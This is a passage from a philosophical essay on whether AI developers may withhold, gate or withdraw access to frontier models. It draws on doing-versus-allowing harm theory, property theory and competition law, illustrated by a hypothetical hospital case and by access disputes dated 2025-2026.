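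*McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005) makes a more general objection. McMahan wanted a distinction between killing and letting die that did not already contain a moral judgement. Yet he holds that aid can still require the provider's contribution, even when the provider has nothing further to do, if it uses "resources that properly belong to the Provider". The paper replies that resources properly belong to someone if he may rightfully use them, so McMahan classifies some withdrawals as letting die because they are permissible. On the paper's analysis, you let something happen only if it would have happened the same way had you made no decision. Closing an account fails that condition, so the developer causes the resulting harm. But the paper denies that causing a death is in itself harder to justify than letting someone die, so the fact that the developer causes harm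 does not by itself show that closing the account is wrong.

The objection shows how easily a developer could argue in a circle. The developer might say that it needed little justification for cutting off the hospital because it only allowed the harm, and that it only allowed the harm because the model was its own to withdraw. The second step assumes much of what the developer set out to show. McMahan himself warned in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993) that the intuitions behind the distinction may be less well grounded than one would like.

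### Four other treatments

Matthew Hanser puts these cases in a third category, preventing people from being saved, alongside killing and letting die. He thinks that preventing someone from being saved infringes a negative right, as killing does, but that other things being equal it is morally no worse than letting someone die. It is worse if the resources the victim needs do not belong to the agent. If Hanser is right, the developer's interference with the hospital is not enough to show that the developer needed a weighty justification.

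In *Doing Harm, Allowing Harm, and Denying Resources*, Hall (2008) also distinguishes three categories, but he calls the third denials of resources and thinks it differs morally from both of the others. Whether someone may deny a resource depends largely on who has a right to it. Hall thinks people have rights against ordinary injury independently of political arrangements, whereas a political society can distribute resources. On his view, the developer and the hospital would have to look at the rules their society has, or ought to have, for distributing access to such models.

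Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland rank enabling harm between doing and allowing it, and they explain enabling with three cases about a cart. In Push, Sue pushes a cart down a hill and it injures Bill. In Stay Back, the cart is already rolling, and Sue fails to put a rock in its way. In Remove, a rock would have stopped the cart, but Sue takes it away. Barry and Øverland look for two features: a relevant action, meaning that the explanation of how Sue contributed refers to something she did, and a complete causal process running from that action to the injury. Sue does harm in Push, which has both features, allows it in Stay Back, which has neither, and enables it in Remove, which has only the action. Someone comes to harm as a result of what doers and enablers do, but Barry and Øverland think a doer can better control whether this happens, which is their reason for the ranking.

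In *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, Woollard (2019) finds this account too dependent on physical forces. Barry and Øverland explain a complete causal process in simple cases by the transfer or release of energy, but Woollard observes that a donation through internet banking or the enactment of a new law can also form part of an unbroken sequence. When Bob drives Victor's own car out of the boulder's path, he transfers no energy to Victor. Woollard still counts this as doing harm, because we normally expect others to leave alone the property we are using. If Bob drives away his own car, he only enables the harm.

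For Woollard, then, the important question about a removed barrier is who had a claim to it on grounds other than need. Victor needs Bob's car as badly as his own, but Bob's car does not belong to him. Woollard counts enabling harm as a way of allowing it, but holds that allowing harm by acting differs morally from allowing it by doing nothing. A developer that closes the hospital's account would therefore need somewhat more justification than one that never opened it, but much less than one that deleted the hospital's own software.

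### How people classify the carts

In *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, Barry, Lindauer and Øverland tested whether ordinary people recognise a third category. They ran three experiments, each with 240 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They added a fourth case, Interpose, in which the agent puts down a rock that stops the victim from getting out of the cart's way. Each case had a culpable version, in which the agent knew of the danger and could have avoided contributing with little sacrifice, and an innocent version, in which he could not have been expected to know. Each participant read one of the eight versions, so 30 people judged each version in each experiment.

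Participants in the first experiment chose between "doing harm" and "allowing harm", and those in the second could also choose "enabling harm". In the third, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the agent should compensate the victim.

| Case | Chose "allowing" over "doing" (culpable / innocent) | Chose "enabling" from three options (culpable / innocent) | Mean support for compensation (culpable / innocent) |
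|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 17% / 43% | 13% / 53% | 6.17 / 4.87 |
| Stay Back | 90% / 93% | 20% / 17% | 4.27 / 2.63 |
| Interpose | 40% / 60% | 53% / 77% | 6.00 / 2.60 |
| Remove | 37% / 80% | 37% / 63% | 5.87 / 2.50 |

In the first experiment, judgements about Interpose and Remove fell between those about Push and Stay Back. When participants had three options, "enabling" became the most common answer for both, though in the culpable version of Remove only one more person chose it than chose "doing". Barry and colleagues conclude that philosophers should replace the twofold distinction with a threefold one.

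The evidence for this is mixed. More than half of those who read the innocent version of Push also called it enabling, although Push is supposed to be the clearest case of doing harm. Some people may have chosen the word because it sounded less accusing. The descriptions also leave out who owned the rock and who put it there, so the experiments cannot show whether people care about what McMahan, Hanser and Woollard consider important.

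The third experiment is more helpful for judging developers. Participants thought that someone who knowingly removed a rock owed almost as much compensation as someone who knowingly pushed the cart. If the person who removed the rock couldn't have known of the danger, they thought he owed no more than someone who had stood by innocently. People who applied the same standard to developers would judge a developer harshly for cutting off a hospital it knew was under attack, but leniently for closing a dormant account it had no reason to think anyone depended on.

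### Five versions of the hospital case

The table applies these accounts to five versions of the case. In all of them, the hospital would have repaired the flaw if it had had the model. The philosophers themselves wrote about nets and respirators, not this case.

| What happens | McMahan | Hanser | Hall | Barry and Øverland | Woollard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer never releases the model | Allows harm | Allows harm | Allows harm | Allows harm | Allows harm by inaction |
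| The developer switches off hosted access | Allows harm | Prevents rescue, on a par with allowing | Denies a resource; depends on who has a right to it | Enables harm | Allows harm by action |
| It does so after the hospital gave up its alternatives | Allows harm, but may let its earlier conduct turn into doing harm | Prevents rescue; worse if the hospital now has a claim to access | Denies a resource; the hospital may have gained a right to it | Enables harm | Allows harm by action, unless the hospital now has a claim to access |
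| The developer disables weights that the hospital downloaded | Does harm if the hospital was already using them | Prevents rescue; worse than allowing if the copy is the hospital's | Denies a resource that may be the hospital's by right | Enables harm | Does harm if the copy is the hospital's |
| A third party forbids a willing developer to serve the hospital | Does harm if it ends an existing service | Prevents rescue; worse than allowing | Denies a resource; depends on who may allocate it | Enables harm | Does harm if the hospital has a claim to the service |

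The accounts differ most over the downloaded weights. A developer cannot normally take back a copy, but it could build in a hidden switch or a licence check that stops the program from running. On Barry and Øverland's view, stopping the program belongs in the same category as closing a hosted account, because both remove something that would have stopped the attack. That seems wrong if the hospital has its own copy on its own machines, and it supports Woollard's complaint that Barry and Øverland pay too little attention to who has a claim to the barrier.

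McMahan's test distinguishes the two, but it has an odd consequence. Under this test, if the hospital had downloaded the weights but not yet run them, the barrier would not yet be working, so the developer would merely allow the harm. The hospital's complaint seems unlikely to depend on whether its staff had already started the program.

The accounts differ on third parties because they treat ownership differently. McMahan and Hanser both judge a third party more harshly than the developer, because the third party neither provided the model nor owns it. Barry and Øverland classify both parties' acts as enabling. They could still treat the third party's act as harder to justify, but they would need a different reason.

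### Reliance

The third of the five versions is probably the most familiar to organisations that buy software. A hospital that gets a model that scans its systems well is likely to cancel its old scanner, and may stop paying outside experts to test those systems. If the developer then closes the hospital's account, the hospital is worse off than if it had never used the model.

*McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* calls it absurd to think that we are never allowed to withdraw aid that we were free not to give. This is convincing for a leukaemia patient whose treatment stops, because he ends up roughly where the disease would have left him without treatment. It is less convincing for the hospital, which would have kept its old defences if the developer had offered it nothing.

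Frances Kamm's account of letting die, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, helps explain the difference. She thinks letting someone die can be easier to justify than killing, partly because the victim loses only life he would have had with the agent's help. People have a stronger claim to what they have independently of that help. When a hospital's account closes, it loses only the developer's help if it kept its old scanner, but if it gave the scanner up, it has also lost protection it used to provide for itself.

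The 2005 paper describes a patient in a similar position. A machine supplies him with a drug, and his body adapts to it so thoroughly that he would quickly die of shock if the supply stopped. According to the paper, switching off the machine kills him because it produces a new cause of death. The hospital has similarly adapted to the model, but the danger still comes from criminals, and the hospital chose to dismantle its own defences.

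Reliance can matter on McMahan's account too. In one statement of his view, someone who withdraws aid lets the victim die, provided that he did not cause the victim's need for it. Elsewhere McMahan says that someone who infected the victim and then withdraws aid still only lets the victim die by withdrawing it, but that the withdrawal lets the earlier infection become a killing. A developer that persuaded the hospital to scrap its old scanner has some responsibility for the hospital's need, and a good deal if its sales staff promised that the service would continue. If its contract said plainly that access could end at any time and the hospital scrapped the scanner anyway, the hospital shares the responsibility.

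A sceptic may suspect that withdrawing access seems worse than never granting it only because people dislike losing things more than not getting them. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the first programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Only 22 percent preferred the same programme when it was described as one in which 400 people would die. Closing a hospital's account may likewise seem worse than never opening one because the hospital sees it as a loss rather than a missed gain, even if patients would suffer the same injuries either way.

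Kamm replies that the difference between doing and allowing harm does not depend on how people see losses. We may not run over one healthy person to get five others to hospital for an anti-venom they will soon need, even though all six stand to lose their lives. Her reply defends the general distinction, but does not show that withdrawing a model is worse than never offering it. Reliance is a better argument for that, because a hospital that has come to rely on the model is less safe after losing it than if it had never had it, however anyone describes the choice.

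This argument also limits what the developer owes. If the developer gives the hospital enough notice to restore its old defences, the hospital will be roughly where it would have been without the model, and closing the account should need little more justification than never opening it. If it needed much more, developers would have a reason not to offer hospitals anything. When a danger is too urgent for notice, the developer could temporarily scan the hospital's code on its behalf, which would protect the patients without letting anyone else use the model.

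Two disputes between AI companies show how much notice can vary. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, which makes coding software. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told TechCrunch that it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI. On August 28, 2026 OpenAI announced that it intended to end access for Cursor, another maker of coding software, after SpaceX bought it, and proposed November 12 as the date, 11 weeks later. Neither company said it was concerned that the customer would do something dangerous with the models. A company may have a good reason not to supply a rival, but that reason seldom requires it to stop within a week, and the customer's own users have to find an alternative.

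### The directive of June 2026

In the most important real case, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026, three days after their release. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Says US Limits Foreign Access To Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic then switched off both models for everyone.

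CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic extended the suspension to Americans to make sure it complied. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), a press release and so a weak source, cites reports that the company could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time.

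The government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards meant to stop people from using Fable 5 for certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) says officials had reportedly found ways to bypass these safeguards. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (National Law Review, 2026), Anthropic described the problem as narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The same article calls the order the first known use of US export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds. An Associated Press report, *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026), describes the order as the government's most significant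 step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models.

Few customers can have given up their alternatives in three days, and Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available, so the argument from reliance is weaker here than it would have been after a year. But National Law Review warned that companies whose systems automatically adopt the newest model might already depend on Fable 5 without having decided to, and advised them to look for internal tools and customer services that used it. Losing the model could interrupt work at such a company even if all its staff were American.

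Access returned in stages. O'Brien reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were limiting new models (in OpenAI's case, GPT-5.6 Sol) to customers the Trump administration had approved. The public could again use a Fable model by September 1 at the latest, when Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available.

The limits on GPT-5.6 Sol raise a different question from the June order. Sol was new, so the limits kept people outside the approved group from getting a tool but didn't take away one they were using. If OpenAI could have refused the limits, its decision was close to ordinary gating, with the government advising on whom to admit. If it could not, the government stopped a willing developer from serving people, as in the last version of the hospital case.

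### Why a ban needs a different justification

In April, Anthropic could at least argue that Mythos Preview was its own to withhold. The US government could not argue this about Fable 5, because it had not built the model and was not protecting its own property or computing time by forbidding Anthropic to serve a hospital in Canada. In McMahan's terms, the government was closer to the passer-by who moves a net than to the firefighter who provided it.

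A chain of events often counts less against the person who began it if it runs through someone else's free decision. The government did not switch off the models itself, but its order required Anthropic to cut off foreign users, so that decision was hardly free. Woollard's remark that a new law can be part of an unbroken sequence applies equally to an order. The position of American users is less clear. Anthropic chose to cut them off, but if it had no quick way to tell them apart from foreigners, officials should have foreseen that it would. The difficulty of telling users apart is a weaker excuse for Mythos 5, which went only to a small group of partners Anthropic had selected.

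A government that bans access also overrides two willing parties, the developer and the customer, so it owes both of them reasons. If one developer refuses a hospital, another may still accept it, but a government can forbid every developer in its territory from serving it. The June order was narrower, since it named two models from one company and did not stop foreigners from using the others.

This does not make a ban harder to justify in every case. A government has a responsibility to protect people from attack, and a hospital's need for a model does not cancel the claims of people whom criminals might use it to injure. If the danger is serious, the government resembles Rickless's passer-by, who takes the net from one person to save five. When a model threatens third parties, a government that answers to voters is in some ways better placed to decide whether it should be released than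 the company that hopes to sell it. But the government has to justify a ban by that danger, while a developer may sometimes be entitled to refuse access for its own reasons, such as not wanting to supply a competitor.

Objections to the June order mostly concern whether the government met this requirement. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Disables Top-Tier AI Models After US Order Limiting Foreign Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the order gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted it to do so under a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted by EIN Presswire). Anthropic had a commercial interest in objecting, and two months earlier it had withheld most of its own evidence about Mythos Preview.

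That comparison is only partly fair to Anthropic. The company's fear in April of helping criminals would also have been a reason for officials not to publish a working method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. But it is not a reason to keep the method from Anthropic, which could have used the details to repair the safeguards. If the company's account is accurate, withholding the method from it made the danger harder to remove.

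Nationality was also a crude way to decide whom to exclude. A method of bypassing safeguards works equally well for American and foreign criminals, and the order excluded foreign engineers at Anthropic who might have helped fix the problem. Export controls exist to keep technology from foreign powers, so officials may have used the law they had available rather than the one that fitted best. That could excuse an emergency order lasting a few days. The excuse weakens the longer an order remains in force, because the government has time to explain the danger to the developer and replace a ban on foreigners with a rule about what users may do.

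## Whether a model is its developer's to withhold

Woollard and Hanser both judge withholding something more leniently when it belongs to the person withholding it. Much of the case for treating a developer as a bystander therefore depends on whether the model belongs to the developer. Legal title can't settle this, because critics of withholding are asking whether the law should give companies that title, and on what conditions. The developer therefore needs a general account of how people come to own things.

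### The researcher and the waterhole

*Anarchy, State and Utopia* (Nozick 1974), which defends strong property rights and a minimal state, gives the account most favourable to developers. It still limits property rights through what Nozick calls the Lockean proviso, adapted from John Locke. Someone who takes an unowned thing does not gain a permanent right to it if losing the use of it leaves other people worse off, unless he compensates them. The proviso covers only this kind of loss, so a manufacturer who buys materials and then outcompetes an existing seller does not violate it.

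Under the proviso, a person may not appropriate the only waterhole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. An owner also may not charge whatever he likes if all the other waterholes dry up through no fault of his. The owner of the only island in an area may not order a shipwrecked sailor off it as a trespasser. Nozick thinks this is because the owner's right never extended that far, not because the sailor's need overrides it.

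He contrasts these owners with a medical researcher who makes an effective new drug from common chemicals and refuses to sell it except on his own terms. Other people can buy the same chemicals, so the researcher has not deprived them of anything. Patients who cannot get the drug are no worse off than if he had never made it. The proviso concerns how an acquisition affects other people, not how badly they need the result, so the researcher may control the entire supply of a life-saving drug without violating it.

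If a developer is like the researcher, it has a right to withhold its model from the hospital's maintainer. She might still complain that it is callous, since people can act badly within their rights. If the developer is like the owner of the waterhole, it has no right to turn her away.

### What goes into a model

Developers train models on enormous amounts of writing, most of it by people with no connection to the company. Copying a text leaves the original in place, so readers can still read the same public pages and rivals can train on them. Published research on how to build models also remains available to others. In this respect a developer has an even stronger case than the researcher, who used up some chemicals.

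But the researcher presumably paid for his chemicals, whereas much of the writing had owners who may not have been asked. If they were entitled to refuse permission and nobody asked them, the developer's title to the model is defective for a reason unrelated to the proviso. The natural remedy is to pay the writers or stop using their work. It is not obvious why the developer should instead have to give access to a hospital that wrote none of it.

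A broader argument is that the public has a stake in the model because its value comes largely from what millions of people knew and wrote down. The usual objection is that contributing to something does not make you a part-owner. A programmer's teachers, for example, don't own her programs. Nozick asks whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or has merely wasted his juice. Any one writer's contribution to a model is about as diluted as the juice. But together the writers supplied much of what the model was built from, so the argument supports a collective claim better than an individual one.

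Even if the training data gives the public a collective claim on a model, that claim need not include a right to use it, just as owning shares in an airline does not entitle someone to free flights. The developer could satisfy the claim by paying taxes, publishing what it learns or giving the public some say over how it uses the model. If release would be dangerous, the public would bear the risk and might prefer the developer to withhold the model. The training data therefore gives the public a stronger claim to an explanation for the withholding than to access.

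The maintainer's own claim could be stronger than this. Suppose she published the hospital's software for anyone to read, and the developer trained its flaw-finding model partly on her code. Her work then helped produce a tool that could protect it, and the developer will not let her use that tool. She can object on grounds of reciprocity, as a stranger could not, though her objection is weaker if her licence required nothing in return.

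Two companies cannot use the same chip at once, as they can with text. The researcher's purchases did not make chemicals scarce, but a developer that buys a large share of the most advanced chips makes it harder for others to train a comparable model. Nozick thinks that nobody may buy up all the drinkable water in the world, even from willing sellers. He expects this almost never to happen, because the price of the remaining water rises as one buyer accumulates more. Chips also differ from water because manufacturers can make more of them when developers are willing to pay. A university that wanted to train its own model has a better complaint about the scarcity than the hospital, which never wanted chips. A developer that bought chips mainly to keep them from others would be much closer to the waterhole's owner.

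The developer's claim to a model also depends on what others would have built without the developer. Nozick describes a man who finds a medicinal substance in a remote place and takes all of it. At first he makes nobody worse off, because nobody else would have found it. Over time it becomes more likely that somebody would have, which may limit his rights over the substance, such as the right to bequeath it. Nozick applies similar reasoning to patents. He argues that people who invent the same thing independently should be free to use it, and that a patent should last roughly as long as independent discovery would have taken.

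For a frontier model that period is probably short, since several companies are building similar systems. But a developer that merely keeps its weights secret, unlike one that holds a patent, leaves others free to build an equivalent. It loses this defence if it obstructs its rivals, for instance by forbidding customers to develop competing models or by lobbying for rules that only it can meet. Nozick worried that people would be less likely to try to reinvent something they knew had already been invented. Announcing a powerful model seems unlikely to discourage rivals in this way, since OpenAI restricted two of its own models in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

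Most developers therefore resemble the researcher more than the owner of the waterhole, but that could change. If a government banned every other capable model, the remaining developer would be like the owner of the only waterhole that had not dried up. Nozick says in a footnote that the situation would be different if the owner had kept his water through special precautions. A developer could make the same argument if its model survived the ban because it alone had invested in security.

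A developer may also have helped to create the danger. Suppose criminals are attacking a hospital with a model the developer released last year, while the developer withholds a newer one that would find the flaws in the hospital's code first. The developer's products have then made the hospital worse off. The proviso concerns appropriation, so it does not strictly apply, but its rule about compensation is a sensible guide. Scanning the hospital's code would be fitting compensation.

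Nozick's proviso is very easy for owners to satisfy. He admits that it compares people's situation with a baseline so much poorer than a society with private property that violations arise only in catastrophes or on desert islands. A hospital that cannot protect itself from criminals with advanced models is still better off than it would be if nobody had ever owned anything. Anyone who thinks this comparison is too lenient on owners needs a different objection to withholding.

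### Property as a restriction on everyone else

One such objection is that an owner who declines to share is not leaving other people alone. In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, Hale (1923) responded to the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who thought that a government protecting property merely stops people from using force against owners. Hale pointed out that the government also stops people from using the owner's things peacefully. The owner decides whether to lift this prohibition, so others will often do what he wants to get it lifted. They may pay five cents to eat a bag of peanuts, or do unpleasant work for low wages because the law forbids them to eat food that belongs to others.

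The philosopher G. A. Cohen made a similar argument about money. *Freedom and Money* describes a woman who is too poor to visit her sister in Glasgow. She is able to walk onto the train, but if she does so without a ticket, the staff will physically stop her or put her off. Cohen concludes that her poverty makes her less free, whereas many people would say that she is free to go and merely lacks the means. He thinks this is true even if freedom is only the absence of interference by other people, because he sees property as a distribution of rights to interfere.

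On this argument, describing Anthropic as an owner who took nothing from anyone leaves out the interference needed to enforce its ownership. If someone copied the weights of Mythos Preview onto a hospital's computers, the maintainer could run the copy without using Anthropic's machines or electricity, and Anthropic would still have its own copy. Officials who made her delete it would be interfering with her, however good their reasons. The woman in Cohen's example needs only the fare, but money would not help the maintainer, because a developer that withholds a model refuses even people who can pay.

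The argument fits hosted access less well. Hale distinguished an owner's power to withhold property, which depends on the law, from a labourer's power to withhold services, which the law neither creates nor destroys. A developer that refuses hosted access is withholding partly property and partly services. Every time the maintainer sends a request, she is asking the developer to do something for her, and the developer can decline without anyone having to restrain her.

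The main difficulty with the argument is that it counts every refusal to share property as a restriction. A man who won't lend his toothbrush restricts his neighbour just as a developer restricts the hospital, so we cannot use the argument to decide which refusals are wrong. Hale accepted this, writing that to call an act coercive "is not by any means to condemn it". Cohen similarly said that every society makes people unfree in some respects and that this alone is no reason to condemn it. Others have drawn stronger conclusions. *Are Markets Coercive?*, a post on a libertarian blog, reports that progressive legal scholars and conservative critics of liberalism now both cite Hale to indict capitalism.

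The argument is still useful because it changes who has to justify what. An owner does not have to defend each refusal from scratch, but somebody has to be able to defend the rules that allow it. The usual defence of property in inventions is that people would invest less in making things if others could take them. That is a good reason to let a developer charge for a model, but a weaker reason to let the developer keep it from everyone, because a model nobody may buy earns nothing directly.

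Cohen also compares two people who cannot board a plane. The airline blocks one because she has no ticket, and the state blocks the other because she has no passport. He sees no reason to call only the second unfree. Likewise, a foreign engineer who lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a government order was no more restricted than one whom Anthropic might have turned away itself, though only Anthropic could claim to own the model.

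### Dependence on a supplier

The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, unlike Nozick's proviso or Hale's argument, applies specifically to a hospital that has access and could lose it tomorrow. On his view, one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices whenever it likes, without having to take the other's interests into account. A slave with a kind master may never receive an order he dislikes, but he is still unfree because he depends on the master's continuing goodwill.

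A hospital that relies on a hosted model is in a mild form of this position if the developer can close its account at will, and Pettit's complaint applies even if the developer never does. The maintainer may hesitate to criticise the company in public, or may accept a price rise or new conditions she would otherwise have fought. Organisations in a gated programme have particular reason to be careful, because the developer chose them individually and could presumably replace them.

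Pettit thinks that whether refusing to supply something counts as interference depends on what people could normally expect. In his view, a pharmacist who refuses for no good reason to sell an urgently needed medicine does interfere with the customer. Nozick's researcher also keeps a medicine from someone who needs it, but the pharmacist runs a shop where people expect to buy medicines. A developer that sells hospitals hosted access to its model is like the pharmacist, while one whose model has never left the company is more like the researcher, at least until every hospital needs a model of that kind.

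Everyone depends on suppliers, but that dependence is more worrying when customers cannot easily switch. Nobody thinks a baker dominates his customers, because a customer he turns away can go to another baker. A hospital that could move its scans to an equally good model within a day would likewise have little to fear from the developer's whims. It would be much more exposed if there were only one such model, or if moving took months.

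The hospital can object that the developer's unchecked power is a form of domination, and a developer can often meet this objection without giving up the right to withdraw access. It can bind itself by contract to give notice and reasons, and let an outside body hear appeals. Giving the hospital a copy of the weights would free it more completely, but then nobody could stop the copy from spreading. Transferring the decision to a government doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because officials who can cut off a model without explaining themselves have the same sort of power over its users and its developer.

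### How courts treat refusals

Courts have had to decide when people may refuse to help or trade with others, so their decisions are a useful check on these arguments. The check is only partial, because judges may decline to enforce a moral duty if enforcing it would be impractical.

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a bystander generally has no legal duty to rescue a stranger. Hale wrote more broadly that failing to help someone does not usually lead to punishment or give that person grounds to sue. His exceptions include a driver who has set a car in motion and fails to take reasonable care to stop it, and a person who breaks a binding promise. Under these rules, the maintainer in the original case would have no claim, because the developer had neither endangered the hospital nor promised it anything. She would have a stronger claim if the developer had contracted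 to scan her code.

Competition law goes further in some cases, although it protects competition rather than people in need. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), a company that owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen had for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It then cancelled the ticket and refused to sell its rival lift tickets even at the retail price. A jury found that it had unlawfully monopolised the market, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the verdict, which cost the company $7.5 million in damages. The Court agreed that even a monopolist has no general duty to cooperate with rivals, but it distinguished turning down a new proposal from ending a long-standing arrangement.

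The Court's reasoning in *Aspen* was mainly about motive, so the case supports less strongly than it seems to the view that withdrawing access is harder to justify than never granting it. The company had given up profitable sales, which suggested that it hoped to gain more later by damaging its rival. A developer that stops selling a dangerous model also gives up revenue, but the same inference would be unsafe because the developer may honestly fear what criminals will do with the model. The judge had told the jury that a refusal is lawful if the company has valid business reasons for it, and preventing crime is presumably one.

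The same opinion cites a 1951 case in which the Court ruled against a newspaper in Lorain, Ohio, that had refused advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a new local radio station. A dominant developer that cut off hospitals for also using a rival's model would be doing much the same thing, and would have little basis for claiming that it was protecting anyone.

Courts are most reluctant to intervene when a company has never sold what it is withholding. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004) concerned a telephone company required by statute to share parts of its network with competitors. A law firm that was a customer of one competitor complained that Verizon filled rivals' orders late or not at all. Regulators had already penalised Verizon, but the Court held that the firm had no antitrust claim. Unlike the lift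 tickets, the services Verizon had to share were not on sale to the public and existed, in Justice Scalia's words, "only deep within the bowels of Verizon". A model that only the developer's staff can use fits that description well.

The opinion gives three general reasons against forced sharing. Companies may invest less if they must share what gives them an advantage, judges are bad at setting prices and terms, and making rivals negotiate may help them collude. None of these reasons implies that the company is morally entitled to refuse. The second is also weaker if a regulator with technical staff, rather than a court, sets the prices and terms.

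Some lower courts in the United States have required owners to share an "essential facility". *The "Essential Facilities" Doctrine in EC Competition Law* (1999) gives the European Commission's definition, a facility or infrastructure that competitors must be able to use to serve their customers. In the Verizon case, the U.S. Supreme Court neither accepted nor rejected the doctrine, but observed that it has no purpose where access already exists. A developer's model is therefore probably not essential as long as a rival sells a comparable one. The Court also noted that a refusal by several companies acting together raises greater concerns than a refusal by one. If the leading developers agreed to keep a model from some class of customers, they could not rely on a single company's freedom to choose whom it deals with.

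European judges began from a similar presumption. *Oscar Bronner v Mediaprint (Judgment)*, a summary of the leading case, includes a passage, apparently by the court's adviser, Advocate General Jacobs, saying that incursions on the right to choose one's trading partners "require careful justification", which places the burden on whoever wants to force the owner to share. Oscar Bronner published a newspaper with 3.6 percent of Austrian daily circulation, according to the judgment on BAILII, a database of court decisions. He wanted to use the home-delivery network of a much larger publisher. In *Bronner* (1998), the European Court of Justice required him to show that the network was indispensable to his business, and he could not, because he had other ways to distribute a newspaper.

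In February 2025 the same court relaxed this requirement for digital platforms. Google had refused to make Android Auto, its system for using phone apps on a car's screen, work with JuicePass, an app for finding places to charge electric cars. The Italian competition authority fined Google more than €102 million. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), a dominant company's refusal can be unlawful even if the app could succeed without the platform, provided that the company did not develop the platform solely for its own business. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) explains that the court distinguished Bronner's case because a digital platform, unlike the delivery network, exists for others to use. Vandenborre, Frese and colleagues conclude in *CJEU Ruling Supports Third-Party Access to Dominant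 Digital Platforms* (2025) that a dominant company is probably breaking the law if it opens an asset to outsiders and later hinders particular ones.

Google could have justified its refusal by showing that no template existed for such apps and that creating one would compromise the platform's security or integrity. Otherwise it had to build the template within a reasonable time, for appropriate payment. An AI developer would find this exception useful, but it covers danger to the platform, and a model that finds software flaws mostly endangers other people. Google first said that only media and messaging apps were compatible, and later cited security and the cost of the work. A developer that cites safety only after a customer challenges its refusal invites suspicion, as Google did.

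American and European judges thus draw a similar distinction between what a company keeps for itself and what it offers to others. For a dominant developer, an unreleased model would count as kept and a general hosted service as offered. A programme like Project Glasswing is harder to classify, because Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to outsiders but only to those it had selected. It is also disputable whether any AI developer is dominant, since several sell models of similar ability.

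Governments sometimes let others use a patented invention without the owner's consent, under a compulsory licence. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, TRIPS, allows this on certain conditions. The owner must be paid, and the applicant must normally have tried to negotiate a licence first, except in emergencies. Competition law can have a similar effect. In *IMS Health* (2004), a case about a protected format for presenting sales data on medicines, the European Court of Justice set three conditions under which a dominant company must license something indispensable. The applicant must be planning a new product that the owner does not offer, the owner must have no objective justification for refusing, and the refusal must eliminate all competition in the market. A biotechnology firm that wanted a withheld model to develop a new drug might meet the first condition,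 but it would seldom meet the last while rival models were on sale.

A compulsory patent licence would not by itself get the maintainer a model. A patent owner has to publish a description of the invention, so the licence only removes a legal obstacle to making it. Developers generally keep their weights secret, so someone with permission to use them would still need a copy. Requiring the developer to hand one over would be a much greater imposition, and an irreversible one. It would also be harder to defend in Nozick's terms, because a secret, unlike a patent, does not stop independent inventors from using their own work.

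### When the developer has to give reasons

The person who wants access bears the burden of proof if the developer has never offered the model to outsiders, rivals remain free to build their own, and the developer did not create the danger. Even the courts most willing to order sharing would probably not do so under those conditions. The maintainer in the original hospital case has to show that the developer had a duty to help her. Until she does, the developer may refuse simply because it would rather not share. The public's contribution to the training data entitles people to some general explanation, but not to a decision on each request.

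Once a developer gives some outsiders access to a model, it should be able to tell a rejected applicant why it accepted someone similar instead. An ordinary reason, such as a shortage of computing capacity, may be enough. By this standard, Anthropic did not owe every programmer access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, but it did owe a reason to the maintainers of critical software whom it left out. Its fear of misuse was a good reason to keep the model from the general public, but a weaker reason to exclude a maintainer of hospital software who could show that she would use it safely.

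The burden on the developer is heavier when people depend on the model and cannot easily replace it. The developer then needs a reason for withdrawing access that takes these people's interests into account, and it should accept some outside check on its power to withdraw access, even if it never uses that power. These obligations are much stronger toward a hospital with no alternative than toward a customer with three good ones.

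A developer bears the heaviest burden of justifying a refusal if it has obstructed the alternatives, or if its own products have exposed people to the danger that the withheld model would protect them from. It can then no longer defend the refusal by saying that it owns the model. It has to show that giving access, even through supervised scans for the hospital, would be more dangerous than refusing.

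## Duties to release or share

Even if the developer in the hospital case only allowed the attack, it may have owed the maintainer help. Someone who walks past a child drowning in a shallow pond also only allows a death, but hardly anyone thinks that is permissible. It is harder to say how much help people owe strangers, and whether an AI developer that owes help must give access to its model.

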